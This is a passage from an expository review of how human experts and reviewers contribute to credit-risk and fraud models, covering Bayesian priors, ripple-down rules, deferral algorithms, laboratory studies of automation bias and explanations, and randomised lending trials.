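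Tasche uses the example of a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers with one default. His baseline, a method common among banks, takes the highest PD that the data do not rule out at a chosen confidence level. It gives 0.17% at 50% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.47% at 95%, so a bank and its supervisor can argue about which level to use. The neutral prior gives 0.20% without requiring a confidence level. A slightly more cautious prior gives almost exactly the same figure.

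Tasche objects that expert priors, which the economist Nicholas Kiefer had explored, replace one subjective choice with another. But a neutral prior also involves an opinion, because under it a probability of default (PD) of 80% is as plausible as one of 0.2%, which no banker believes. Tasche proposes a version that rules out PDs above 10%. This limit adds a modest piece of expert knowledge but barely changes the results.

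The case of 1,000 borrowers is an illustration and doesn't use a lender's records, so it shows how far the methods differ but not which comes closest to later defaults. It also assumes that borrowers default independently, although a recession hits many of them at once. Three hundred loans without a default in one good year are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if defaults were independent. To address this, Tasche extends the estimates to correlated defaults and several years of data. Stronger correlation between borrowers moves the Bayesian estimates towards the more cautious of the confidence bounds.

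A prior is the easiest expert contribution to inspect, because a validator can replace "2 in 200" with other figures and recalculate the PD in a minute. But the reasons for choosing 2 in 200 may exist only in the expert's memory unless the bank makes her write them down.

### Rules added case by case

An expert may find it hard to state what she knows in general but easy to recognise a mistake when she sees one. Ripple-down rules, a technique with a long record in medical laboratories, make use of this. She corrects a finished model one case at a time:

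1. She opens a past loan that the model got wrong, such as a refusal for a borrower who repaid.
2. She picks the facts that justify a different decision, perhaps ten years with one employer and an income that is large compared with the borrower's debts.
3. The software checks whether her rule would spoil any decision that the model got right. If so, she adds conditions until it no longer does.
4. The software stores the rule together with the loan that prompted it. If the rule later fails on another loan, she attaches an exception to that rule and leaves the rest alone.

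Researchers tested this technique on Lending Club data by training boosted trees on 500 loans from 2016 and evaluating them on 10,000 loans from 2018. They counted a repaid loan as a gain of $300 and a default as a loss of $1,000. A credit-risk expert wrote 11 rules, spending about four minutes on each, and the model with his rules earned 10.3% more profit than the model alone. Training the model on 5,000 loans without the rules raised profit by 21.5%. On these figures, about 45 minutes of the expert's time raised profit nearly half as much as 4,500 extra loans did. Adding the same rules to the model trained on 5,000 loans raised its profit by 3.9%.

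Two details weaken the result. The small model had misclassified 195 of its 500 training loans, and the researchers asked the expert to look only at the 24 where the larger model gave a different answer. A bank that really had only 500 loans would have no larger model to point out the most promising mistakes. (Even with this help, the expert could not write a sensible rule for four of the 24.)

The rules increased the number of good loans by 9.1% and bad loans by 8.7%, so the extra borrowers were about as risky as those the model had already approved. That is still a gain, because a lender that simply loosens its cut-off will normally let in riskier borrowers. But the comparison did not include a looser cut-off without the rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra profit came from the expert's insight and how much from lending more.

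Ripple-down rules are excellent for transparency. When a rule decides a case, the bank can print the rule, the loan that prompted it and the name of the person who wrote it. The bank can't do this for cases where no rule applies, which the boosted trees still decide. The test moved from 2016 to 2018, but conditions hardly changed, since the US economy grew throughout.

### Choosing the variables

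Experts can also decide which variables a model uses. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, reduced a Lending Club model from 87 variables to ten. They first trained boosted trees on all 87 and ranked the variables by their influence on the forecasts. They then trained an explainable boosting machine on the top-ranked variables. This type of model adds up a separate curve for each variable, so a person can inspect each one. The training data were loans up to July 2015, and the test data were loans from August 2015 to December 2018.

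With all the variables, the explainable model had an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for the boosted trees and 0.665 for logistic regression. Using more than ten variables brought no substantial improvement. On these data, the bank would lose almost no predictive performance by using the explainable model.

Being able to read the model helped the researchers spot an odd pattern. When the model allowed variables to interact, people with high salaries who wanted small loans looked more likely to default than people with low salaries who wanted large ones. Separately, salary and loan size had the effects a lender would expect. Allowing up to nine such interactions improved the model's detection of defaulters by at most 0.4%, so a bank could leave them all out.

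Schwartz and colleagues list expert opinion among the ways to refine the choice of variables, but they measure only the effects of refinements that come from analysing interactions and correlations. Their results therefore give little evidence of what an expert adds. An expert would have had plenty to discuss in the top ten variables, which include a marker for borrowers whose length of employment is missing from the record and another for borrowers who live in New York State. A lending officer might know that the missing entries belong mostly to retired people, which would be a reason to keep the variable, or that they come from a fault in an application form, which would be a reason to drop it.

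*Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) gives people a larger role. The method starts with a fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of questions that can each settle the case. For example, a tree might refuse anyone with five years or less in their current job, then refuse anyone who has ever defaulted, and approve the rest. Neural networks trained on the same variables are then used to chart how pairs of variables act together. A person uses these charts to decide whether to reorder the questions or add branches, with at most one new branch per question. On a dataset of short-term UK loans, the paper reports a significant improvement over the original tree. The finished tree shows the person's choices, but not why she ignored the other charts.

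A healthcare test involved many more real experts. In *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) let healthcare experts adjust a diabetes model by removing variables and setting limits on plausible values. Across three studies with 174 participants, those with more experience in the field were more confident and more effective when they made the changes by hand. The same probably holds for credit officers, but borrowers, unlike diabetes patients, may tailor their data to the model, for example by applying when their finances look good.

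### Language models in the expert's place

A bank short of experts might ask a language model which variables make sense. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes a system built at the US card company Discover in which language models do whole jobs. One team of agents explores data, constructs variables, trains a model and writes its documentation. Another team validates the model, which includes rebuilding it and judging whether its design is sound. Each team has an agent that acts as judge, and a person can step in. The paper demonstrates the system on datasets about card fraud, card approval and portfolio credit risk.

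Agents of this kind leave a long written trail, but Okpala and colleagues note that people regard them as black boxes because it is often unclear how they reach their conclusions. A validator can check a claim such as "higher card use means higher risk" whether a credit officer or a language model wrote it, but can ask only the officer which loans they had in mind.

Independent review is harder to achieve. If the same language model both builds a credit model and reviews it, the reviewer is likely to share the builder's mistakes. Tests on well-known public data are also less reliable, because a language model may have read articles about the dataset during training, and its advice on which variables matter could be recalled from published results. The Discover system dates from April 2025, so it is a poor guide to how well current models would do the work, but neither concern disappears as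 models improve.

### Sending cases to people

Some knowledge can't go into a model in advance, because an expert acquires it only by looking at the case. Deferral algorithms try to send her the cases where she will help most. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, in which a model hands over any case it is too unsure about. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues objected that the person might be no better on those cases. Their alternative, called learning to defer, also takes account of how often the person is right. With a team of analysts, the ideal rule sends case x to analyst j when

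P(analyst j is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

and no other analyst has a better chance. The vertical line means "given what the file shows".

Counting errors is too crude for fraud, where one kind of mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose the model puts the chance of fraud on a $1,000 payment at 30%. Letting a fraud through costs $1,000, and blocking an honest customer costs $100 in lost business. Approving has an expected cost of $300 and blocking one of $70, so the model acting alone would block. An analyst who judges nine payments in ten correctly, whether they are honest or fraudulent, has an expected cost of

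0.3 × 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.7 × 0.1 × $100 = $37

The analyst's time adds $10, so sending her the payment saves $23. At a 1% chance of fraud, having the model approve the payment has an expected cost of $10, while sending it to her would cost about $21. At 90%, having the model block it costs $10, while sending it to her would cost about $101 because she would let one fraud in ten through. The rule therefore sends her the uncertain payments in the middle. If she has time for only one, she should get the payment with the largest saving. Sending her a payment with a 3% chance of fraud would save only about $7, so it ranks below the one that saves $23.

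The difficulty is estimating how often the analyst is right. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed that the training method of Madras and colleagues may not produce the best rule even with unlimited data, and they proposed a method that does. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick later found that the new method gave poorly calibrated estimates of the expert's chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag had tested their method on a public collection of small photographs, with a simulated expert who, unlike a fraud analyst, was perfect on some of the ten categories and guessed on the others.

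Some of these methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model concentrates on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues consider this unsuitable for real operations. If half the analysts are ill one morning, the model has to decide the cases it never learned to handle, a weakness that would not show up in accuracy measured on a normal day.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) lists further obstacles. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, the basic rule sends her every case, although she should get only those where her colleagues are most likely to err. The methods also need a human decision on every training case. Selective labels are also a problem, because a firm often can't tell whether an analyst was right to decline a purchase.

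Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a system called DeCCaF to overcome some of these obstacles. One model estimates the chance of fraud. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, and training it requires only one analyst's decision per past case. A third component assigns the whole batch of alerts to minimise the expected cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The firm can change these limits every day without retraining anything. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% compared with other deferral methods, though in some scenarios it did no better than they did.

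For wider testing, *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a synthetic dataset on bank-account fraud with 300 test scenarios and 50 simulated analysts, who have different biases and rely on different facts. These benchmarks do change conditions, but mainly by varying which analysts are available to review alerts. A change in the fraud itself would be harder to handle, because an analyst who was excellent at spotting last year's stolen cards may be ordinary at spotting this year's fake invoices, and the system would keep sending her cases based on her old record.

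*PixSim* (2026) describes newer methods that ration reviewers' time as cases arrive or account for analysts' fatigue. It also presents a simulator of instant-payment fraud, calibrated to public data, that adds a deadline for reviewing alerts. If no analyst reaches an alert in time, the payment goes through and is final. Sending an alert to a busy analyst can therefore amount to approving the payment, so a good deferral rule has to account for the length of the queue as well as the analyst's skill.

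The system can record the estimated costs it used to assign a case to one analyst rather than another, so an auditor can inspect that part of the process. The analyst only blocks or approves the case, and gives no reason unless the firm asks for one.

### Simulated experts and familiar datasets

Deferral research relies on simulated experts because few public datasets record several people's decisions on the same cases, and collecting such data is expensive. The usual method starts from the correct answer and adds errors. Alves and colleagues make the errors depend on the details of each case, which is more realistic than adding them at random, but the programmer still decides how much the simulated analyst knows. A good result therefore shows that the algorithm can identify who is good at what, provided that people are as good as the programmer assumed, but it can't establish that a real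 analyst has any knowledge the model lacks.

The lending tests, by contrast, use real experts, or at least the researchers' own judgement, but give them only the same recorded variables as the model. The experts cannot visit a Lending Club borrower from 2016, so these tests may underestimate what a loan officer with soft information could contribute.

Researchers also reuse the same few datasets. Koklev, Schwartz and colleagues, and the ripple-down rules test all used Lending Club loans, so their favourable results are less independent than if each had used different data. The German dataset has been public since 1994, and anyone who now picks "sensible" variables for it has probably seen which ones worked before. Most of these datasets also have selective labels, meaning they record repayment only for applicants who were approved, so they can't show whether an expert would have been right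 to approve someone the lender rejected.

Tests on past data don't involve live decisions. The borrowers can't respond to a new rule, whereas real applicants soon learn what a lender rewards, and fraudsters learn faster. The costs are assumptions, such as the $300 and $1,000 in the test of ripple-down rules. The expert's situation was also unusual, because he wrote his 11 rules for a research project, with the most useful mistakes already picked out for him. A bank would need someone to keep such rules up to date for years, including after their author changed jobs.

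## Laboratory experiments on how reviewers use scores and explanations

Most deferral research simulates the reviewer, but laboratory experiments use real people. Researchers take past loans or payments with known outcomes, vary what each participant sees, and compare the decisions. Because the rest of the task stays the same, they can measure what a score or an explanation adds.

### Better than the person, worse than the model

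Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 732 people online to estimate how likely Lending Club borrowers were to default, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each participant read short profiles of 40 borrowers who took out loans in 2015. The model, a set of boosted trees with an AUC of 0.71, used the same seven facts as the profiles, such as income, credit score and interest rate. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, measured as one minus the squared error of each estimate (the Brier score).

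Green and Chen assigned participants at random to six conditions. The table shows four of them and the model alone.

| What participants saw | Average score | Share of the gap to the model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.757 | 0% |
| Profile and model's estimate, then the loan's outcome | 0.779 | 33% |
| Profile and model's estimate | 0.802 | 68% |
| Profile first, then model's estimate and a chance to revise | 0.813 | 82% |
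| (Model alone) | 0.823 | 100% |

In the other two conditions, participants saw either a list of the facts that had moved the model's estimate or an answer form already filled in with the estimate. Neither had a reliably different effect from showing the estimate alone.

The model helped participants a good deal, but they would have done better still by copying it every time. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that when the model is more accurate than the person, it is easy for the person with the model to beat the person alone, because the person can always follow the model. The harder test is whether the person and the model together beat both the person alone and the model alone. A bank needs the first comparison to decide whether to give its officers a model, and the second to decide whether to keep officers on cases that the model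 could settle by itself.

Green and Chen's participants were also weak forecasters without the model's help. About 26% of the loans in the experiment defaulted, so anyone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806. Participants who judged from the profile alone scored well below that, and those who also saw the model's estimate scored slightly below it. Much of the model's benefit may therefore have come from making extreme guesses more moderate rather than from helping participants tell good borrowers from bad ones.

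The same pattern appears beyond lending. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from medical decisions to spotting fake hotel reviews. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On tasks that involved choosing between set options, such as approving or declining a loan, the shortfall was 0.27.

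These averages combine tasks with very different results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a research team whose AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They got 55% right on their own when spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

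This is discouraging for a loan officer who sees only the file. Meehl's successors found that formulas usually match or beat experts who have the same facts, so her task is probably more like the hotel reviews than the birds. As models improve, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews. But Green and Chen's participants had no information about borrowers beyond what the model had, so the experiment doesn't show what an officer with a new fact could add.

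### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers can follow a model's bad recommendations or ignore its good ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts the first error, automation bias, with the second, algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm aversion*, reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

Loan officers will often see a model appear to make mistakes, even if its PDs are perfectly calibrated. One in 20 borrowers with a PD of 5% will default, and an officer who approved one of them may remember the default as the model's mistake. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. A right to override may therefore make officers more willing to use a model, although the bank would then have to accept the results of their overrides.

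A reviewer has to trust the model on the right cases, as well as by the right amount on average. Green and Chen measured the weight participants gave the model's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for copying it. Ideally the weight would be higher when the estimate was better. When participants judged borrowers, this happened in only one of the five conditions that included the estimate, the one with explanations. In a parallel experiment, 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested or miss their trial if released, and those who saw explanations gave better estimates less weight than worse ones.

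Participants were no better at judging their own accuracy. More confident participants did not make more accurate estimates in any of the loan conditions, and in two conditions they did worse. One of these two, in which participants judged each borrower before seeing the model's estimate, had the highest average score of all the conditions.

The evidence on weights is flawed, however, because Green and Chen graded each estimate against what one borrower did, which depends partly on luck. If a borrower with a true default risk of 10% happens to default, an estimate of 10% is graded as bad, though no reviewer could have known to distrust it. The result on confidence is somewhat more reliable because it averages over 40 borrowers.

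*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers would correct a discriminatory system. In the experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a biased one. According to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, the professionals were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

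This looks like automation bias, but the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported in an earlier summary that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. The two findings are compatible, because people who rarely follow any advice may follow fair and biased advice equally rarely. That would show that they could not tell the two apart, not that they trusted machines too much. A single recommendation seldom reveals bias, since a refusal for one woman looks like any other refusal. A bank is more likely to find the bias by comparing thousands of decisions than by asking each officer to watch for it.

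### When a score changes the cut-off

People can estimate risk more accurately without making better decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an online experiment with 2,140 people, some of whom decided on government loans for home improvements. They separated each participant's estimate of a borrower's risk from the decision that followed, so they could compare people who had seen the model's score with people who had not but thought the borrower equally risky.

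The score made participants' estimates more accurate. It also made participants less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, and this shift reduced government aid by 8.3%. Green and Chen attribute the shift to the score's focus on default, which draws attention away from the programme's other aim of supporting people on low incomes.

An officer at the bakery's bank might normally approve borrowers whose probability of default (PD) she estimates at 5%, but start refusing them once every file shows a PD at the top. The bank's written cut-off would still be 6%, but she would be applying a lower one. Accuracy statistics would not reveal the change. The bank could check for it by asking officers for their own PD estimates and comparing approval rates at the same estimated PD before and after the score was introduced.

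### Explanations in fraud review

The best-known tests of explanations with working professionals come from fraud review at an online retailer. In 2019 the retailer's model, a large collection of decision trees, scored every order. The system automatically approved about 82% of orders and declined about 3%, and it sent most of the uncertain remainder to analysts. Two research teams asked the same three analysts to judge past orders from this uncertain group.

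Both teams tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which explain a score after the model has produced it. On the analysts' screens, each method listed the six facts that had moved the score most. Facts that pushed the score towards fraud appeared in red, and those that pushed it away appeared in green.

In the first experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Analysts got 62% right from the order details alone, 51% when they also saw the score, and between 57% and 60% when they saw an explanation as well. The score cut the average time per order from 60 seconds to 45. The fall in accuracy was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08), and the partial recovery with explanations could easily have been chance.

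*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test under more realistic conditions. It kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, and used 500 orders per condition. It also measured results in money instead of errors. Under its assumptions, approving an honest $100 order brings in $400, including the customer's likely future purchases. Blocking it loses $80 of that on average, because many customers pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. The table gives the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

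| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% |
| Details, score and random facts | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% |

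The score saved 28 seconds per order without a significant change in lost revenue. Most of the saving probably came from fewer referrals, which fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders and which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes each. Adding explanations reduced the saving and did not significantly improve decisions. Analysts did about as well with lists of random facts, or of irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address, as with the real explanations.

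The two experiments gave different results on whether the score made analysts more accurate. In the second, accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but this overstates the score's benefit. Analysts who saw the score approved more orders, and with 15% fraud, approving every order would be 85% accurate. Revenue lost is a better measure of what the analysts contributed. If honest and fraudulent orders had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

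### Trust without error detection

Amarasinghe and colleagues also asked the analysts how sure they were of their decisions. Analysts who saw only the order details were sure of 12% of them. This rose to 24% with the score and to between 27% and 36% with a real explanation. Confidence was highest with LIME, which also had the largest revenue loss, though the difference in losses may be due to chance. The explanations increased confidence, but there was no sign that they helped the analysts catch more fraud.

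Practice is unlikely to explain the higher confidence. The analysts worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so they may have become more confident as they went. But they saw the random and irrelevant lists last, and their confidence fell back to about what it was with the score alone. They could tell poor explanations from sensible ones, but their decisions were about equally good with either.

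An explanation helps a reviewer find errors only if she can check it against other information. Suppose a list shows that a high fraud score came mainly from a delivery address far from the cardholder's home. An analyst who notices a gift message in the order has a reason to discount the score. The list shows only which fact raised the score, not whether it should have. In interviews after the experiment, the analysts asked for this sort of context, including whether the highlighted information was accurate and how it fitted with their own past decisions. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators added value mainly by overriding an algorithm that contradicted itself.

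These explanations also may not accurately show why the model gave a score. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter, applied to the same orders, agreed on only 53% of the facts they listed. LIME put the same fact on nearly 90% of its lists. If a bank used such a list to tell the bakery's owner why the model had marked her down, the reasons she got would depend partly on which software the bank had bought.

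### Designs that change how people use a score

Asking people to make their own estimate before seeing the model's had the best results in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment. Participants' initial estimates for borrowers scored 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model's estimates, apparently because they had learned from its answers on earlier borrowers. Revising their estimates after seeing the model's raised the score to 0.813. In the experiment on criminal defendants, the model's higher estimates raised participants' own estimates by different amounts depending on the defendant's race, and this design cut that difference by about four-fifths.

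The improvement over showing the estimate alone was only 0.011, and judging every case twice takes time. Part of the improvement may have come from people copying the model, since conditions in which they matched it more often tended to score higher. But the design would also give a bank the data to work out how much weight an officer's judgment deserves, because she writes down her own PD before she sees the score.

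Telling participants how each loan turned out had the opposite effect. They saw that each loan either defaulted or did not, and began to give all-or-nothing answers themselves. After the first borrower, the share of 0% answers rose to 2.8 times its earlier level, and accuracy fell.

Feedback looks more promising in a later synthesis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. When people received explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the human and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both, the combination performed better by 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when they should trust an explanation.

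Only ten of the 74 papers gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Green and Chen did assign feedback at random, but without explanations. Berger and colleagues' analysis found no clear difference from feedback without explanations either, so the two findings are compatible. Berger and colleagues add that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and the outcome of a single loan is both delayed and noisy. Instead of reporting single outcomes, a bank might do better to tell an officer that nine of the last 100 borrowers she gave a 5% chance of default did default.

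There is little evidence that showing reviewers the AI's uncertainty helps them. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that showed the AI's confidence and those that did not. A PD already expresses uncertainty, but it does not show an officer whether a 5% estimate is based on ten thousand similar shops or on twelve. Neither the loan experiments nor the fraud experiments tested whether that information would improve her decisions.

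The experiments also did not isolate the effect of requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. Green and Chen's pre-filled form comes close, because it resembles systems in which the model's answer stands unless a person justifies a change, but participants did not have to justify anything. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked analysts in every condition which data they had used, so there was no group without the question to compare against. A written reason gives a validator something to check later, but these experiments do not show whether writing it makes an officer more careful or just less willing to override the model.

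### Online participants and working professionals

The people recruited online for Green and Chen's loan experiment were not credit officers. They rated their familiarity with lending at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and most had probably never seen a loan go bad. In their 2021 paper, Green and Chen reply that professionals share many of the same habits. They cite research that found that financial professionals were more loss-averse than laypeople, and that experience did not protect them from being influenced by a reminder of risk. Other work they cite found that experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did.

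The studies of professionals give this reply some support. The banking and human-resources staff in the Commission's study did not filter out biased advice, and the fraud analysts gained confidence from explanations without making better decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant across their experiments. A bank would be unwise to assume that its officers are immune to these effects.

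The objection applies more strongly to the size of the effects. Combinations of person and model do badly when the person is worse than the model, as someone with no knowledge of lending almost certainly is, but an experienced officer may not be. The fraud studies do not settle this, because they had only three analysts. Having them judge 500 orders per condition measures those three people fairly precisely, but gives little evidence of how much other analysts would differ.

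The professionals also could not gather new information, although they can in their jobs. The fraud analysts had a detailed file, which included the account's history and the location of the customer's device, and they could pass an order to a senior colleague. But they could not phone the customer before deciding, and the experts in the tests on past loans had no way to get new information either.

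## Randomised trials in lending and investment advice

Field trials test human review under conditions closer to those of real work, where a credit officer can telephone a customer and her employer gains or loses money on her decision. Researchers randomly assign applications, lenders or customers to different arrangements, so the results don't depend on which firms or borrowers chose which arrangement. Four such trials used models dating from between 2013 and about 2022. People improved on the model in some of these trials and did worse than it in others.

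### Replacing the underwriter

An underwriter decides whether to grant a loan and on what terms. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the US, which launched an automated underwriting system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to the system or a human underwriter. The trial covered about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, and about 140,000 applications became loans.

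The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. They also carried an interest rate 0.44 percentage points higher.

The gap was widest for loans just below 125% of the car's value. Above that limit, which is $20,000 on a $16,000 car, the lender requires an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers. Lenders bid against each other, so an underwriter who wants to win the loan can offer a risky borrower a low rate on $19,900 without asking for an exception. In this range, the underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the system's borrowers.

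| Result | Underwriters | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, all loans | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Default rate, all loans | about 23.5% | about 21.9% |
| Profit, loans just below the limit | 26.9% | 34.4% |
| Default within three years, loans just below the limit | about 21% | about 13% |

Jansen and colleagues see a conflict of interest here between winning loans and making good ones. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from the loans, not from what the underwriters earned for them. The conflict also can't be the whole explanation, since the system still had a 2.3-point profit advantage on other loans near the limit.

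The underwriters also fell further behind the system on difficult cases. The system earned about 4.2 points more profit than they did on borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, and 1.8 points more on the rest. This may be surprising, since a person can look more closely at an unusual file.

The trial gives a lender a good idea of what might happen if software took over its underwriters' decisions, but it didn't test whether underwriters could improve the software's decisions by checking them. The profit figures are per loan, so if the underwriters' lower rates won more business, the difference in total profit was smaller than 10.2%.

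### Letting lenders adjust the model

Costello and colleagues tested a milder change, in which lenders kept their model and some got more freedom to depart from it. The 428 firms in their trial let customers pay later, as when a flour mill delivers $5,000 of flour to a bakery and sends a bill due next month. The firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. A neural network introduced in 2017 produced the score, using millions of past transactions to predict late payment.

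At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the firms got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Many firms need a Credit2B report to approve credit, and moving the slider changed the limit in the report. Firms with the slider were told by email and in a webinar to use it when they had private information about a customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

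Before the trial, the credit that firms gave differed from the recommended limit by an average of about 51%. This gap then grew by 18 percentage points more among firms with the slider than among firms without it. When the researchers compared the credit that different firms gave the same customer in the same month, the difference was 13 points. The slider didn't change how much firms lent in total. Firms with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit from the safest customers to some that the model rated lower.

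The share of credit that went from on time to up to 30 days late fell by 13% more than in the control group, and fewer bills went to collection agencies, which suggests that the firms were not merely indulging favourite customers. The improvement was limited to private customers with little public information. The firms were also more likely to have written notes about the customers whose credit they changed most. One note quotes a customer's promise, made out of gratitude for generous terms, that "we will eventually pay you guys", which a neural network trained on payment records would have had trouble using.

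The results were worse where many suppliers competed for the same customer. These customers' credit scores fell 1.2 points relative to the control group, and more of them paid late. Yet total orders grew 68% more at firms with the slider. Costello and colleagues suggest that the firms knowingly took on risk to win sales, which a model trained only to predict late payment would never recommend. The 68% figure is uncertain, because a jump in sales on credit would normally increase total lending, which did not rise. The order data also cover each firm as a whole, so it is unclear whether the extra orders came from the contested customers.

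Sutherland (2021), discussing the trial in *Technology is changing lending*, summarises its argument that the slider led firms to depart from the recommended limits, and that these departures were followed by larger falls in late payment and by bigger orders. Costello and colleagues attribute both results to the firms' discretion. However, Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so nobody observed how the firms used it. The firms might also have started to watch their customers more closely after receiving an email that asked what they knew about them. The researchers asked some firms about this, and the seven that replied said they had not changed their staffing or incentives.

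The outcome is also much milder than a default on a bank loan. About 40% of the customers were already behind on a payment when the trial began, and the researchers followed results for only two months after the first slider decisions. One of the three researchers sat on the vendor's advisory board. The team had not registered in advance which groups of customers it would compare. An algorithm later searched for the groups with the largest effects and found similar ones, but it measured how much firms changed their lending, not whether the changes improved results.

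### Showing the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement*, by Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu, describes a field experiment that compared a person alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. The car lender's trial had no joint decisions, and in the slider trial even the control group had some discretion. In this experiment, loan evaluators decided on each application by themselves, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided again. Some had limited information about the applicant and others had a rich file, and within each group only some saw the reasons for the recommendation. The journal's reference number for the paper dates from 2022, so the algorithm is probably at least that old.

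The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' first decisions and the algorithm's. In the laboratory, most combinations of person and model failed to beat both the person and the model alone. The result is especially impressive because the algorithm was already highly accurate, as Lu told ASU News. The gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse.

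According to the article, loan officers did better when "encouraged" to question the algorithm, but Lu describes a narrower treatment. The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Seeing these factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it helped them spot the contradictions between recommendations and factors that made overrides worthwhile. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing a bakery's loan application while listing a long payment record and low debts among its main reasons.

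According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's page of research summaries, the AI's reasons increased the benefit of evaluators and AI working together when evaluators had a lot of information, and reduced it when they had little. Evaluators with little information probably had too few other facts to check the reasons against.

In a related experiment by Lu and Zhang, *1+1>2?* (2025), evaluators did not improve on the machine when given only a large amount of information or only explanations. When given both, they achieved a lower default rate than the machine did alone. The two results support each other, though less than results from unconnected research teams would.

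Lu also says that working together made lending fairer, in the sense that evaluators rejected fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. This benefits those applicants, but it doesn't show whether men and women, for instance, were treated more equally. *1+1>2?* offers more direct evidence on that question, because gender gaps shrank when evaluators had both a rich file and explanations.

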